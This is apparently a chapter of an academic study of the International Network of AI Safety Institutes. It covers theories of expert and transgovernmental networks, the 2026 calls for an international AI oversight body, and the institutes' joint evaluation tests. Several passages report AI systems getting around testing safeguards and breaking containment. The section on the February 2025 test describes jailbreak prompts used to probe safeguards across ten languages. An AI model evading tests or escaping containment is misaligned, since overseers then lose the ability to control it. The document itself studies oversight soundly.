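The Network comes closest to meeting the criterion of shared tests of validity. Its members agree that evaluators should fix their objectives before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check for errors and state how uncertain the results are. They have not settled how to test whole AI systems or how much detail to publish when it could help someone misuse a model. Haas suggests identifying members of an epistemic community by checking whether the key variables and equations in their models agree. Similarly,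 we could check whether two institutes would give the same score to the same record of an AI model's behaviour.

Agreeing on a standard is also easier than keeping to it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28 per cent. The papers came from the wider research field and not from the Network, so they are only indirect evidence about the institutes, but they suggest that independent checking is not yet a habit in the field the institutes draw on. When several institutes run the same test, they are at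 least trying to establish that habit.

Another difficulty with this criterion is that scientists in many fields would accept the Network's rules about clear objectives and repeatable methods. Accepting such rules may show that the officials belong to a profession, which Haas distinguishes from an epistemic community in his table.

The remaining criterion is a policy aim, and it is doubtful whether texts confined to measurement still contain one. The argument that they do starts from Haas's definition, which requires common practices directed at a set of problems and does not mention legislation. The members want evaluators to make their conclusions understandable to policymakers, so they evidently expect governments to use the results. Their aim could be summarized as getting governments to test advanced AI systems, use compatible methods and take the findings into account. This is a policy,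 and some governments might not have adopted it on their own.

The Network's members have published nothing about what a government should do with a finding. One government could respond to a worrying result by restricting the model, while another could respond to the same result by investing in better defences, and both would have followed the Network's advice. The ozone scientists, by contrast, identified policies for states to adopt. The Network's members are closer to Kapstein's central bankers, and may agree on even less, because the bankers at least agreed on what the catastrophe would look like.

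The officials may have a stronger common aim that they keep out of joint texts because some of their governments would object. Cross thinks researchers can infer a network's motives from its founding documents as well as from interviews, but official documents are poor evidence of motives when ten governments must agree to every sentence. If interviews showed that most of the officials privately favoured, for example, mandatory tests before release, the case for an epistemic community would be considerably stronger.

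On the published evidence, the Network partly meets the criterion of shared validity tests and weakly meets the other three. It may be better described as a transgovernmental network, which Cross distinguishes from an epistemic community. In transgovernmental networks, regulators or judges from different countries exchange ideas so that they can do their own jobs better at home. Exchanging testing methods fits this description well.

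Another possibility is that the officials belong to an epistemic community whose boundaries differ from the Network's. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Haas's theory to AI researchers, engineers and campaigners, mainly in the United States and Europe. He found that they strongly shared causal beliefs and pursued common policy projects, such as putting autonomous weapons on the international agenda, though he acknowledged that others doubted the group's coherence on military AI. He wrote before the institutes existed, but if some of their staff came from this wider community and brought its beliefs with them, its influence on governments would not depend on the Network, and we should not credit the Network with it.

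### From shared knowledge to national positions

The argument that the institutes' officials influence policy as experts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments are uncertain about advanced AI.
2. The institutes' staff agree about it.
3. The staff have access to the people who decide.
4. Therefore the staff shape their governments' positions.

Governments are uncertain about what AI models can do, but they may be quite sure what they want from AI, such as economic growth or a military advantage. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics whom Cross discusses, thinks leaders turn to experts for technical details but rarely for guidance on basic political questions. A minister could ask the institute whether a model is dangerous without ever asking whether the country should slow its development.

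Haas would reply that technical and political questions are not easy to separate. A government that learns that a model can attack hospital computers may change its view of its own interests. This seems right for some findings, though it makes experts' influence depend on how dramatic the findings are. Cross adds that greater uncertainty gives experts an opportunity to influence policy, but they may not be able to use it.

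The theory assumes that the institutes' staff agree. They do on many questions about method, but their agreement about risk is unproven. A defender of the theory could point out that Adler's arms controllers were influential although they belonged to several factions, so complete agreement is evidently not necessary. But those factions agreed enough to support one policy over its rivals, and there is little sign so far that the Network's members do.

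Too much agreement would also be a problem. Haas observes that the ties within an epistemic community strengthen its members' commitment to their beliefs and discourage them from recanting. This helps scientists who have the right theory to withstand political pressure, but the institutes work in a young field whose best methods keep changing. If the staff of ten institutes have read the same papers, used the same software and worked for the same few companies, they may all overlook the same danger, and ministers may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The open questions in the February summary are therefore reassuring, even though they weaken the claim that the officials form an epistemic community.

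Most of the institutes are part of a government or report to one, which seems to give them a great advantage in access, but that access is limited. An institute usually has one parent ministry, and decisions about AI also involve ministries for defence, trade and finance, which have their own advisers and may never read an evaluation report. Cross's claim that access is unproblematic for communities inside formal structures is therefore too optimistic. Working inside government also makes it harder for officials to disagree with the minister in public.

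Access is likely to matter most early on and on technical questions. Anthony Zito's study of acid rain policy in the European Union, which Cross reviews, concludes that experts have a better chance of influencing policy while the costs of change are still unknown and existing policies are unclear. Haas concludes from John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the post-war economic order that agreement among experts had an effect only in areas away from the main political struggles. If this holds for AI, institute staff should have more influence on testing guidance than on, for example, export controls for computer chips. Their opportunity may also be temporary. Belfield predicted in 2020 that the AI community would have less opportunity to influence policy as the terms of debate became fixed and the issue became more political.

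Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A government might consult its experts, understand them perfectly and still do what it had always intended. Haas himself notes that states have often reacted differently to the same expert consensus. The conclusion could also be true even if the Network had no effect, since each institute could advise its own government without ever meeting the others.

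Haas proposes a research procedure, much like process tracing, that he calls straightforward but painstaking. Researchers first identify the community's members and find out what they believe from their early publications, speeches and interviews. He also asks researchers to compare countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity.

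For the Network, this would mean comparing its members with similar countries outside it. Germany would be a useful comparison because its government was still deciding how to set up an institute while others were already working together in the Network. Kenya would also be useful, as a member without a named institute. If officials have to work closely with foreign colleagues to absorb a common view, the Network should have changed Kenyan policy less than Canadian or Korean policy. Such a difference could have other causes, though, because Canada and Korea also have more money, researchers and AI companies than Kenya.

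## How a network without a treaty can work, and what a treaty would add

Officials who disagree about the dangers of AI can still influence each other's governments through routine cooperation. Suppose Canadian testers adopt a British method because it saved them a month of work in a joint test. They can do so without sharing the British testers' theory of how AI causes harm or wanting the same policy. Scholars of transgovernmental networks study this kind of influence. Their theory assumes less agreement among officials than Haas's does, but its critics expect such networks to fail where governments' interests conflict. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of some twenty countries and about 400 scientists asked for a more formal international body. Whether one is necessary depends largely on how seriously conflicting interests weaken the existing network.

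### Transgovernmental networks and their neighbours

Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, observed that parts of governments often deal directly with their counterparts abroad. They called these dealings transgovernmental when cabinets and heads of government do not control or closely guide them. Two weather services that work out how to exchange data may well fit this definition, but an ambassador who delivers a message from the foreign ministry does not.

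They described two activities, policy coordination and coalition building. In policy coordination, officials consult each other to make their own work easier, and regular contact slowly changes their attitudes. In coalition building, officials ally with a foreign agency against another part of their own government. For example, an institute that fears a budget cut might ask a foreign partner to tell the finance minister how much the partner relies on the institute's work. Coalitions could be an important source of influence for the Network, but they would be hard to document because the officials have good reason to keep quiet about them.

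Thirty years later, Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) treated such contacts as a normal way of governing. She describes the state as a collection of regulators, judges and legislators who each have counterparts abroad, and sorts their networks by purpose. Information networks exchange experience and good practice, enforcement networks help members enforce national laws across borders, and harmonisation networks align national rules. The Network is mainly an information network. Its best practice document is a small step towards harmonising test methods, but its members don't enforce rules together, and most have none of their own.

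The Network fits Keohane and Nye's definition less neatly. American cabinet members announced its membership and their departments hosted the launch, so politicians guide it to some extent. Its joint tests and technical drafting fit better, because few ministers have a view on how to score an AI agent.

Raustiala (2002), in *The Architecture of International Cooperation*, studied networks of securities, competition and environmental regulators. He found that they often spread the rules of large economies to smaller ones, and that they tend to support treaties more than replace them. He also points out that a common standard becomes more useful with every country that adopts it. Ten institutes with ten different testing methods would have to reconcile 45 pairs of methods before they could compare all their results. If they agreed on one reference method, each would only have to compare its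 own method with that one.

CSIS expected the Network to work in much this way. In 2024 it advised the American government to use the Network to shape safety practices that would mostly affect American companies, and noted that the European AI Office might draw on the Network's work when writing its codes of practice. The G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems but does not define either term technically, and CSIS thought the institutes could fill that gap. With shared definitions, governments could measure systems on the same scale and still choose how much robustness to require.

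Several other kinds of international bodies work on AI. They differ from a transgovernmental network mainly in who takes part and what their decisions oblige states to do.

| Kind of body | Who takes part | What it produces | Legal effect on states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgovernmental network | Technical officials | Shared methods, guidance, working contacts | None by itself | The Network |
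| Treaty body | Member states, with a permanent staff | Decisions, inspections, reports on compliance | States must do what the treaty requires of them | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Standards organisation | National standards bodies and experts, many from industry | Detailed technical standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) |
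| Summit | Heads of government and ministers | Declarations and promises | Usually none | The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley |
| Scientific assessment panel | Scientists who do not represent their governments | Reports on the state of knowledge | None | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |

CSIS warned that the G7, the UN, the OECD and others compete for the same small group of officials who know something about AI safety. These bodies can also build on one another's work. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on any relevant international standards. A Network document probably does not count as one, since membership of the Network is not open to every country. If ISO adopted a method from that document as a standard, governments would have a legal reason to use it.

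### From a meeting to a national rule

The theory implies four steps between a Network meeting and a change in national policy, starting with repeated contact. Officials who see each other every few months learn whose work they can trust and whom to call when a test gives a strange result. A British tester may mention on the phone a failed experiment that she would never put in a published report.

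The officials then begin to share tools. If two institutes run the same software, they can send each other a test as a file instead of describing and rebuilding it. In Seoul in July 2026, members demonstrated their evaluation tools to each other, including an Engineering Playbook that the UK AI Security Institute had just released. Tools can also spread choices that nobody discussed. A default setting might determine how many attempts a model gets at a task, and testers in ten countries may leave it unchanged.

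The next step is for members to agree on a common text. Negotiating the wording shows them where their practices differ, and officials can cite the finished text at home. Such a text is soft law, meaning written commitments or guidance that states follow without being legally bound to do so.

Finally, the officials use the text in their own jobs. Because they helped write it, they know the reason for each recommendation and can defend it to a sceptical colleague. They have also put effort into it and would look foolish if their institute ignored it. The effects should appear first in guidance, which does not need a legislative vote.

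A chain like this can fail at any point. The official who negotiated the text may change jobs, or the ministry's lawyers may prefer their own wording. If each of the four steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time once the previous one had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The true rates are unknown, but even in a well-run network, many texts will probably have no effect in many member countries.

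If this mechanism is at work, researchers should find the same people drafting both the common text and the national guidance. Countries that sent active participants should also adopt the text sooner than countries that only attended.

### The members' written commitments

The members have promised each other little in writing. In the Seoul Statement, which preceded the Network, governments said only that cooperation "may include" coordinated research, shared resources and jointly developed evaluations. The mission statement is worded just as cautiously. The coordinator cannot give the members orders.

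The bilateral memoranda of understanding are more specific. Such a memorandum records what two governments intend to do, usually without creating legal obligations. The British Foreign Office's guidance on treaties and memoranda advises officials to write "will" in a memorandum and keep "shall" for treaties, to avoid confusing the two.

| Agreement | What the two sides intend | What they leave open |
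|---|---|---|
| UK and US, April 2024 | Close work between the institutes, at least one joint test of a publicly available model, possible staff exchanges | Whether either side gets the other's results on unreleased models |
| UK and Canada, May 2024 (renewed October 2026) | Shared expertise, secondments, joint research | Whether either government changes its guidance as a result |
| UK and Australia, May 2026 | Shared insights into capabilities and risks, joint research, staff exchanges, work on international best practice | Whether Australia adopts the practices that the institutes develop |

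The British and American memorandum is the only one of the three with a numerical target, which was a single test. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* quotes ministers from both countries who stress identifying risks early and strengthening safeguards, but none mentions a duty to act on what the institutes find.

The agreements are still useful. With a memorandum, staff know that their minister approves of the cooperation, which makes it easier to justify travel, share documents and lend people to a foreign institute for six months. A government can still break its word, though its partners may be less helpful next time. In 2026, American developers temporarily stopped giving the British institute early access to models because their own government objected, and the 2024 memorandum gave Britain no legal remedy.

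Britain is a party to all three agreements, so much of the contact within the Network runs through one institute. This fits Raustiala's finding that networks spread the practices of leading countries to others. Britain is also building such ties with Norway, which is not a member of the Network. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, British and Norwegian ministers committed in November 2026 to explore closer work between the UK institute and AI Norway on testing and evaluation.

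### Measured effects in other fields

Securities regulation offers some of the best evidence on whether transgovernmental networks change national policy. Insider trading is buying or selling shares using important information that the public does not have. In *The World Price of Insider Trading*, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002) counted 103 countries with stock markets. Before 1990, 34 of them had laws against insider trading and 9 had prosecuted someone under those laws. By the late 1990s, 87 had laws and 38 had prosecuted someone.

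Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, compared countries statistically and concluded that cooperation among regulators helped to spread insider trading rules. The United States was an early and powerful regulator of insider trading, and its Securities and Exchange Commission signed memoranda of understanding with foreign counterparts, much as the British institute has done in AI.

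Statistical comparisons of this kind cannot completely rule out that a regulator's American ties and its new law have the same cause. A regulator that already wants tougher rules is more likely to seek out American partners. The American regulator also had more to offer than the institutes do. It could share evidence with foreign investigators and, most importantly, it supervised a market that foreign companies wanted to enter.

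In the counts from the 1990s, 49 of the 87 countries with a law had never prosecuted anyone under it. Bhattacharya and Daouk found that companies' cost of raising money from shareholders did not fall after a country passed its law, but did fall after the first prosecution. If the same is true of AI, researchers who count new testing guidelines would overestimate the Network's effect unless they also check whether anyone runs the tests.

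Like the Network, the Committee of European Securities Regulators produced voluntary standards. In *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks and the domestic adoption of standards* (2011), Maggetti and Gilardi mapped the contacts among the committee's members and compared each regulator's position with its record of adopting the standards. Regulators from countries with larger financial industries tended to be more central, especially among the newer EU members. The central regulators also adopted the standards more promptly.

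We would expect this from the four-step chain, because officials at the centre of a network do most of the shared work. But prompt adoption doesn't prove influence, since a central regulator may adopt a standard quickly because it describes what the regulator already does. If the UK institute were the first to follow the Network's guidance on automated testing, this might only show that British staff had a large part in writing it. Later adoption by a less central member such as Kenya could be better evidence of the Network's influence.

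The European committee also worked alongside binding EU law, and the Network has no equivalent. Even so, European governments decided after the financial crisis that voluntary coordination was too weak. In 2011 the committee was replaced by the European Securities and Markets Authority, which can draft binding technical rules for the European Commission to adopt. National regulators that do not follow its guidelines must explain why.

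### Where voluntary cooperation breaks down

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Verdier (2009) challenges the optimism of Slaughter and others about such networks. He argues that regulators answer to their own legislatures and industries, so they are not free to pursue the best technical solution together. When a common rule would cost one country's companies more than another's, each regulator defends its own side. And when countries gain by breaking a rule they have all accepted, a network has no way to monitor or punish them.

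Verdier's cases include banking, securities and competition. The Basel rules on bank capital owed much to American and British power, as Kapstein's account also suggests, though they look like a success for expert cooperation. Verdier expects networks to do well at the useful work of spreading information and solving technical problems when the solutions hurt nobody.

Testing AI involves problems of both kinds. When the institutes choose a format for test reports, almost any common format is better than ten different ones, and no one gains by secretly using another. They may argue over whose format to use, because the country that wins avoids having to switch, but each would still rather compromise than have no common format. It is much harder to agree that developers must finish a long series of tests before they release a model.

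Two hypothetical countries, A and B, each decide whether to require such tests. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | B requires tests | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A requires tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A does not | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Countries A and B are both better off if both require tests (3 points each) than if neither does (1 point each). But whatever B does, A gains one point by not requiring them, because its developers release their models sooner. The same is true for B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and more information about testing methods does not solve it.

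A treaty could change the payoffs. If a country lost 2 points for failing to require tests, it would do better to require them whatever the other country did. Inspectors would need to detect more than half of violations, because at 40 per cent the expected penalty would be only 0.8 points, less than the one point gained by cheating. Verification is therefore essential to such a treaty, and the institutes' skills would matter at least as much under it as they do now.

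Slaughter's supporters could reply that governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation without a treaty. If each country requires tests only as long as the other does, then with the numbers above, a country that cheats gets 4 points once and 1 point every year afterwards, while a country that cooperates gets 3 points every year. Cooperation is the better choice if a country values next year's points at least a third as much as this year's. Most governments would meet that condition on ordinary questions of regulation.

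The reply is less convincing for advanced AI, because some governments believe a short lead could bring a lasting advantage. A government that believes this will care less about its partners' goodwill in five years' time. Each country also has to notice when the other stops requiring serious tests, but a government could keep the rule while quietly accepting weaker tests. How much the Network can achieve by goodwill alone depends on how competitive governments think AI is, and technical agreement among their officials will not settle that.

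Verdier's objection would be weaker if AI safety were mostly about avoiding accidents that also hurt the developer, because a company and its government would have their own reasons to test and would mainly need to know how. The objection is strongest for dangers to people in other countries.

### Whether influence needs a mandate

Many people who want stricter AI policy doubt that a body without powers can influence anything important, but they may mean different things by "powers". An international body could have authority over governments, which would normally take a treaty. A national law can give an institute authority over developers without a treaty. Or governments could simply have a duty to respond to the findings they receive.

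In other fields, some bodies have influenced governments without having authority over them. National regulators adopted the European committee's voluntary standards. The agencies on the space debris committee could not bind states, but UN guidelines drew on their work. Both examples, however, involve technical guidance, where governments had little to lose.

The Financial Action Task Force is a harder case for Verdier, because it deals with a subject on which governments have reasons to cheat. Governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has no treaty. Its members review each other's laws and publish lists of countries with serious weaknesses. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that listed countries became more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the task force recommends. She attributes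 much of the pressure to banks, which treat listed countries as riskier places to do business.

A network can therefore put real pressure on governments without a treaty. But the task force judges national policies and publishes the results in a form that markets use, and the Network does neither. It is unclear whether investors or customers would react the same way if the Network listed countries with poor AI testing. They would have to believe that the list was fair, and the countries with the largest AI companies might refuse to be on it.

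An easier change would be to borrow the European duty to comply or explain. Each member government could promise to reply publicly to every Network document within, say, six months, and to give reasons for any recommendation it rejects. Governments would still be free to reject any policy, but ministers would see the documents, and the replies would provide much better evidence of the Network's influence than exists today.

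The Network can probably influence testing methods and guidance without a mandate. It is much less likely to persuade a government to delay or restrict a valuable product when other countries do not, and more members or better documents would do little to change that.

### The call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal for more control over the most advanced AI models. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems.

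The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available in every region. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

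Much of this would not require a treaty. The Network already works on common evaluation standards, and national laws could make testing mandatory. The institution's proposed verification role is different, because states would have to let outsiders check what happens on their territory. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

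The IAEA illustrates what a treaty can add. States sign safeguards agreements that oblige them to declare nuclear material and admit inspectors, and the agency can report violations to the UN Security Council. It also has its own staff and a regular budget, so its work does not depend on which government is the coordinator. An AI treaty with similar powers could let evaluators test a model before release without negotiating with its developer, and make it harder for a new government to end the cooperation.

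Inspectors would have a harder job with AI than with nuclear material. They can weigh uranium, but someone can quickly copy a trained model onto other machines. A treaty also does not guarantee that states will obey it. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but the country later announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

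High compliance with a treaty can also be misleading about its influence. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than what they would have done anyway. An AI treaty that every government was happy to sign might restate current practice and have no influence on policy.

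The most serious obstacle may be who would join, since a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the list at the launch. The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). If the United States did not join, a treaty would not oblige it to make its developers submit to tests. The countries that did join could still require tests for models sold within their borders, but they could also do this through national law without a treaty.

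### The scientists' letter

Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a narrower body in an open letter on 13 October. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, it would set standards for containment (keeping an AI system inside its developers' test environment) and maintain a registry of serious security incidents, which the scientists want to become public eventually. They think developers should at first keep models capable of cyberattacks physically separate from outside networks, and they consider voluntary commitments by companies insufficient.

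David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that it was prompted by AI models breaking containment during tests (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The proposal's narrow focus makes it more practical than a general regulator, because containment failures are easier to define than dangerous capabilities and developers gain from learning how their competitors' safeguards failed.

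But a company that reports an accident also risks lawsuits and bad publicity, so each company has a reason to leave reporting to others. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it supports the scientists' view that reports should be compulsory. A national law could require them. An international registry would be most useful for incidents that cross borders, or where the victim is in one country and the developer in another.

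Some people doubt that a new body is necessary. CNA reports that Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, and that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Containment standards are meant to prevent poor engineering, so LeCun's diagnosis hardly counts against them. It is a better argument against a broad treaty that assumes more extreme dangers.

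### The case for distributed institutions

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that governments may come to rely on evidence about AI from the companies they want to regulate. He agrees with the leaders that testing and independent evaluation are essential, but doubts that a single institution should be in charge. He proposes building expertise in many countries and connecting it.

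The internet is his main example. Separate organisations write its technical standards, allocate its addresses and coordinate its domain names, and none of them runs the whole internet. Internet security developed in a similar way. An American response team emerged after the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988. Other countries and companies built their own teams, with no world authority over them, and in 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to exchange information.

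Komaitis thinks the AI safety institutes could develop along these lines. Evaluators in Nairobi may notice a language problem that testers in Silicon Valley miss, and a test in London should give results that people in Nairobi can compare with their own. He thinks this would require, among other things, common standards, secure ways to share sensitive information, accreditation of institutes and a way to get controlled access to models.

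His proposal is practical because governments can begin without the agreement of every major power. It also reduces the risk that everyone repeats a central body's mistake. The analogy with the internet is weaker on enforcement. Network operators gain from following common standards because they want their systems to connect. A response team can usually examine the attacked computers because its own organisation runs them, but an AI institute often cannot examine a model unless a foreign company lets it.

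Komaitis points out that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. This strengthens his case for more independent expertise, but it also makes a distributed system depend on a few companies granting access. Fifty accredited institutes would not help much if five companies denied them access. A government would have to require it, and the developer's home government could do so most effectively.

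He and the leaders may disagree less than the title of his article suggests. The leaders ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms, and only to explore a new institution. A small treaty body could check that tests take place and leave the testing to the institutes. This division of work would fit Raustiala's finding that networks and treaties often work better together.

### What happened to the proposals by December 2026

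No government appears to have created either body by early December, though in October Komaitis counted more than 30 countries behind the appeal by Finland and Norway. The closest thing to a follow-up was a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted in Paris on 9 November.

Nine countries and nine companies signed the resulting text, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Early press reports listed six countries and ten companies. The signatories cite the Finnish and Norwegian appeal from September as part of the groundwork for their cooperation, but their language on a new institution is weaker. The appeal asked states to explore creating one, while the signatories speak of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

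They went further on evaluation, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their tests in a standard format and to create a public repository for those findings. They also named the Network among the existing bodies that could make methods and results more comparable. This recognition is politically useful, but they gave the Network no money, deadline or right to a reply from governments.

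The scientists' concerns also appear in the Paris declaration. The signatories see value in classifying incidents consistently and sharing timely information about serious ones, but they did not create a registry or set common rules for containment. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

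The two lists of signatories also show that the Network's member governments did not act as a group on international oversight, although they could have used the Network's meetings to prepare a common position. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission supported the September appeal at its launch. Canada, France, Japan and Britain signed in Paris. Korea and the United States were on neither list. The members' technical agreement on testing evidently did not produce agreement on what institution should oversee it, which is roughly what Verdier would predict.

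The UN has not made much progress towards a common institution either. On 25 November, one of the General Assembly's committees approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected to it. The draft was a Russian proposal about the UN's role and developing countries' access to AI, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), which gives 42 abstentions. It was separate from the Finnish and Norwegian idea, but the vote suggests that a new UN institution would face difficult negotiations.

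Some European governments have instead asked the EU for measures that would not require a worldwide agreement. Finland and Estonia asked for a plan to respond to serious AI incidents, and Hungary had earlier pressed for a network of national contact points in case developers lose control of their models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports both requests, citing Politico.

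Canada has been promoting a body somewhere between the Network and a treaty organisation. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts in September and said that it would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The proposed board is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to monitor the global financial system. The Financial Stability Board has no treaty and cannot bind its members, but it has a permanent secretariat, its members review each other's policies, and it reports to the G20. A similar arrangement would let AI evaluators report directly to heads of government, which they cannot do through the Network.

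On 3 December, days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon called the need for such a board "more urgent". When reporters asked whether governments had confirmed they would set it up, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). At the same event he announced C$2 million for cybersecurity research at the Canadian institute, funding that needed no one else's agreement.

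## Three joint tests and what they showed

Canada wants a new international board to evaluate AI models. The Network's members have already tried this on a small scale, running three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The institutes mainly wanted to find out whether testers in different countries could get the same result from the same model. At first they could not, and governments that plan to base rules on test scores need to know why.

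| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed models, tested as agents |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in 10 languages, cybersecurity tasks | Fraud and data leakage in 9 languages, cybersecurity tasks |
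| Software | Moonshot and Inspect | Moonshot for languages, Inspect for cybersecurity | Moonshot for languages, Inspect for cybersecurity |
| American role | Joint leader | Helped with the cybersecurity analysis | Not listed as a participant |

Inspect is the British testing framework, and Moonshot is a similar open-source toolkit from Singapore. The Network never chose one of them for all its testing.

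### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes began a pilot joint test in October 2024, and their technical staff met every week. They chose a Meta model that anyone could download. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they knew that two of their three benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but they wanted to practise testing together.

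One of these benchmarks was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples. But the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore, 94.8 in Britain and 96.4 in the United States.

The institutes exchanged code and read the model's responses together. They traced the gap to two technical choices: how the software found the answer in the model's text (parsing) and how much text the model could write. An invented problem shows how these choices can change a score. A shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pencils, plus 5 single pencils. How many pencils does it sell?

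1. The model writes out its working: 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 + 5 = 101, so the shop sells 101 pencils.
2. The software stops the model when it reaches a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. If the limit is too low, the response may end at 96.
3. The parser looks for the final answer. If it takes the last number it finds, it will pick 96 from the shortened response. If it only accepts a number after the words "the answer is", it will find nothing even in the complete response.
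4. The software compares the result with 101 and marks the model wrong, although the model could solve the problem.

After the institutes fixed the code, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 percentage points to 96.2. That increase equals about 83 problems on the benchmark's standard test set of 1,319.

The British and American institutes reported margins of error of 0.6 and 0.5 points. These match the standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, for a test of 1,319 problems. For the British score, the standard error is √(0.948 × 0.052 ÷ 1,319), which is about 0.006, or 0.6 points. A software mistake had put Singapore's original score off by roughly ten times as much. Margins of error calculated this way don't account for such mistakes, because they measure only chance variation.

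The gaps were wider on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. This time the institutes had deliberately written different prompts:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed, and refined for this benchmark | 82.7 |

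The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the correct answer is "Charles Darwin" and the model writes "English naturalist Charles Darwin". Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.67. If the prompt tells it to copy only the shortest correct phrase, it can score 1 without understanding the passage any better. A prompt can also raise the score by making clear that the model may decline to answer.

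The Americans changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so we cannot tell which change helped more. But none of the three scores was a mistake, so the institutes could not have reached a single number here by fixing bugs. They would first have had to agree on whether to measure the model's best performance or its performance with an ordinary prompt.

This could matter a great deal for policy. If the three governments had passed identical laws banning models that score below 80 on such a test, the United States would have allowed this model, and Britain and Singapore would have banned it.

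On the remaining benchmark, the American institute tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The prompts included examples of reasoning in English even when the question was in another language, which may have hurt the model's performance. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers could help them design a fairer test.

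### Safeguards in ten languages

The members followed this up in their next test, which they presented in Paris in February 2025. They wanted to know whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. Singapore and Japan led this part of the work. The testers took 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members translated them into nine languages, but only some of them into Cantonese and Farsi.

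A third AI model graded the responses. Testers use this method, called LLM-as-a-judge, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of responses. Reviewers who knew each language then graded the responses themselves, and their grade counted if it differed from the AI's.

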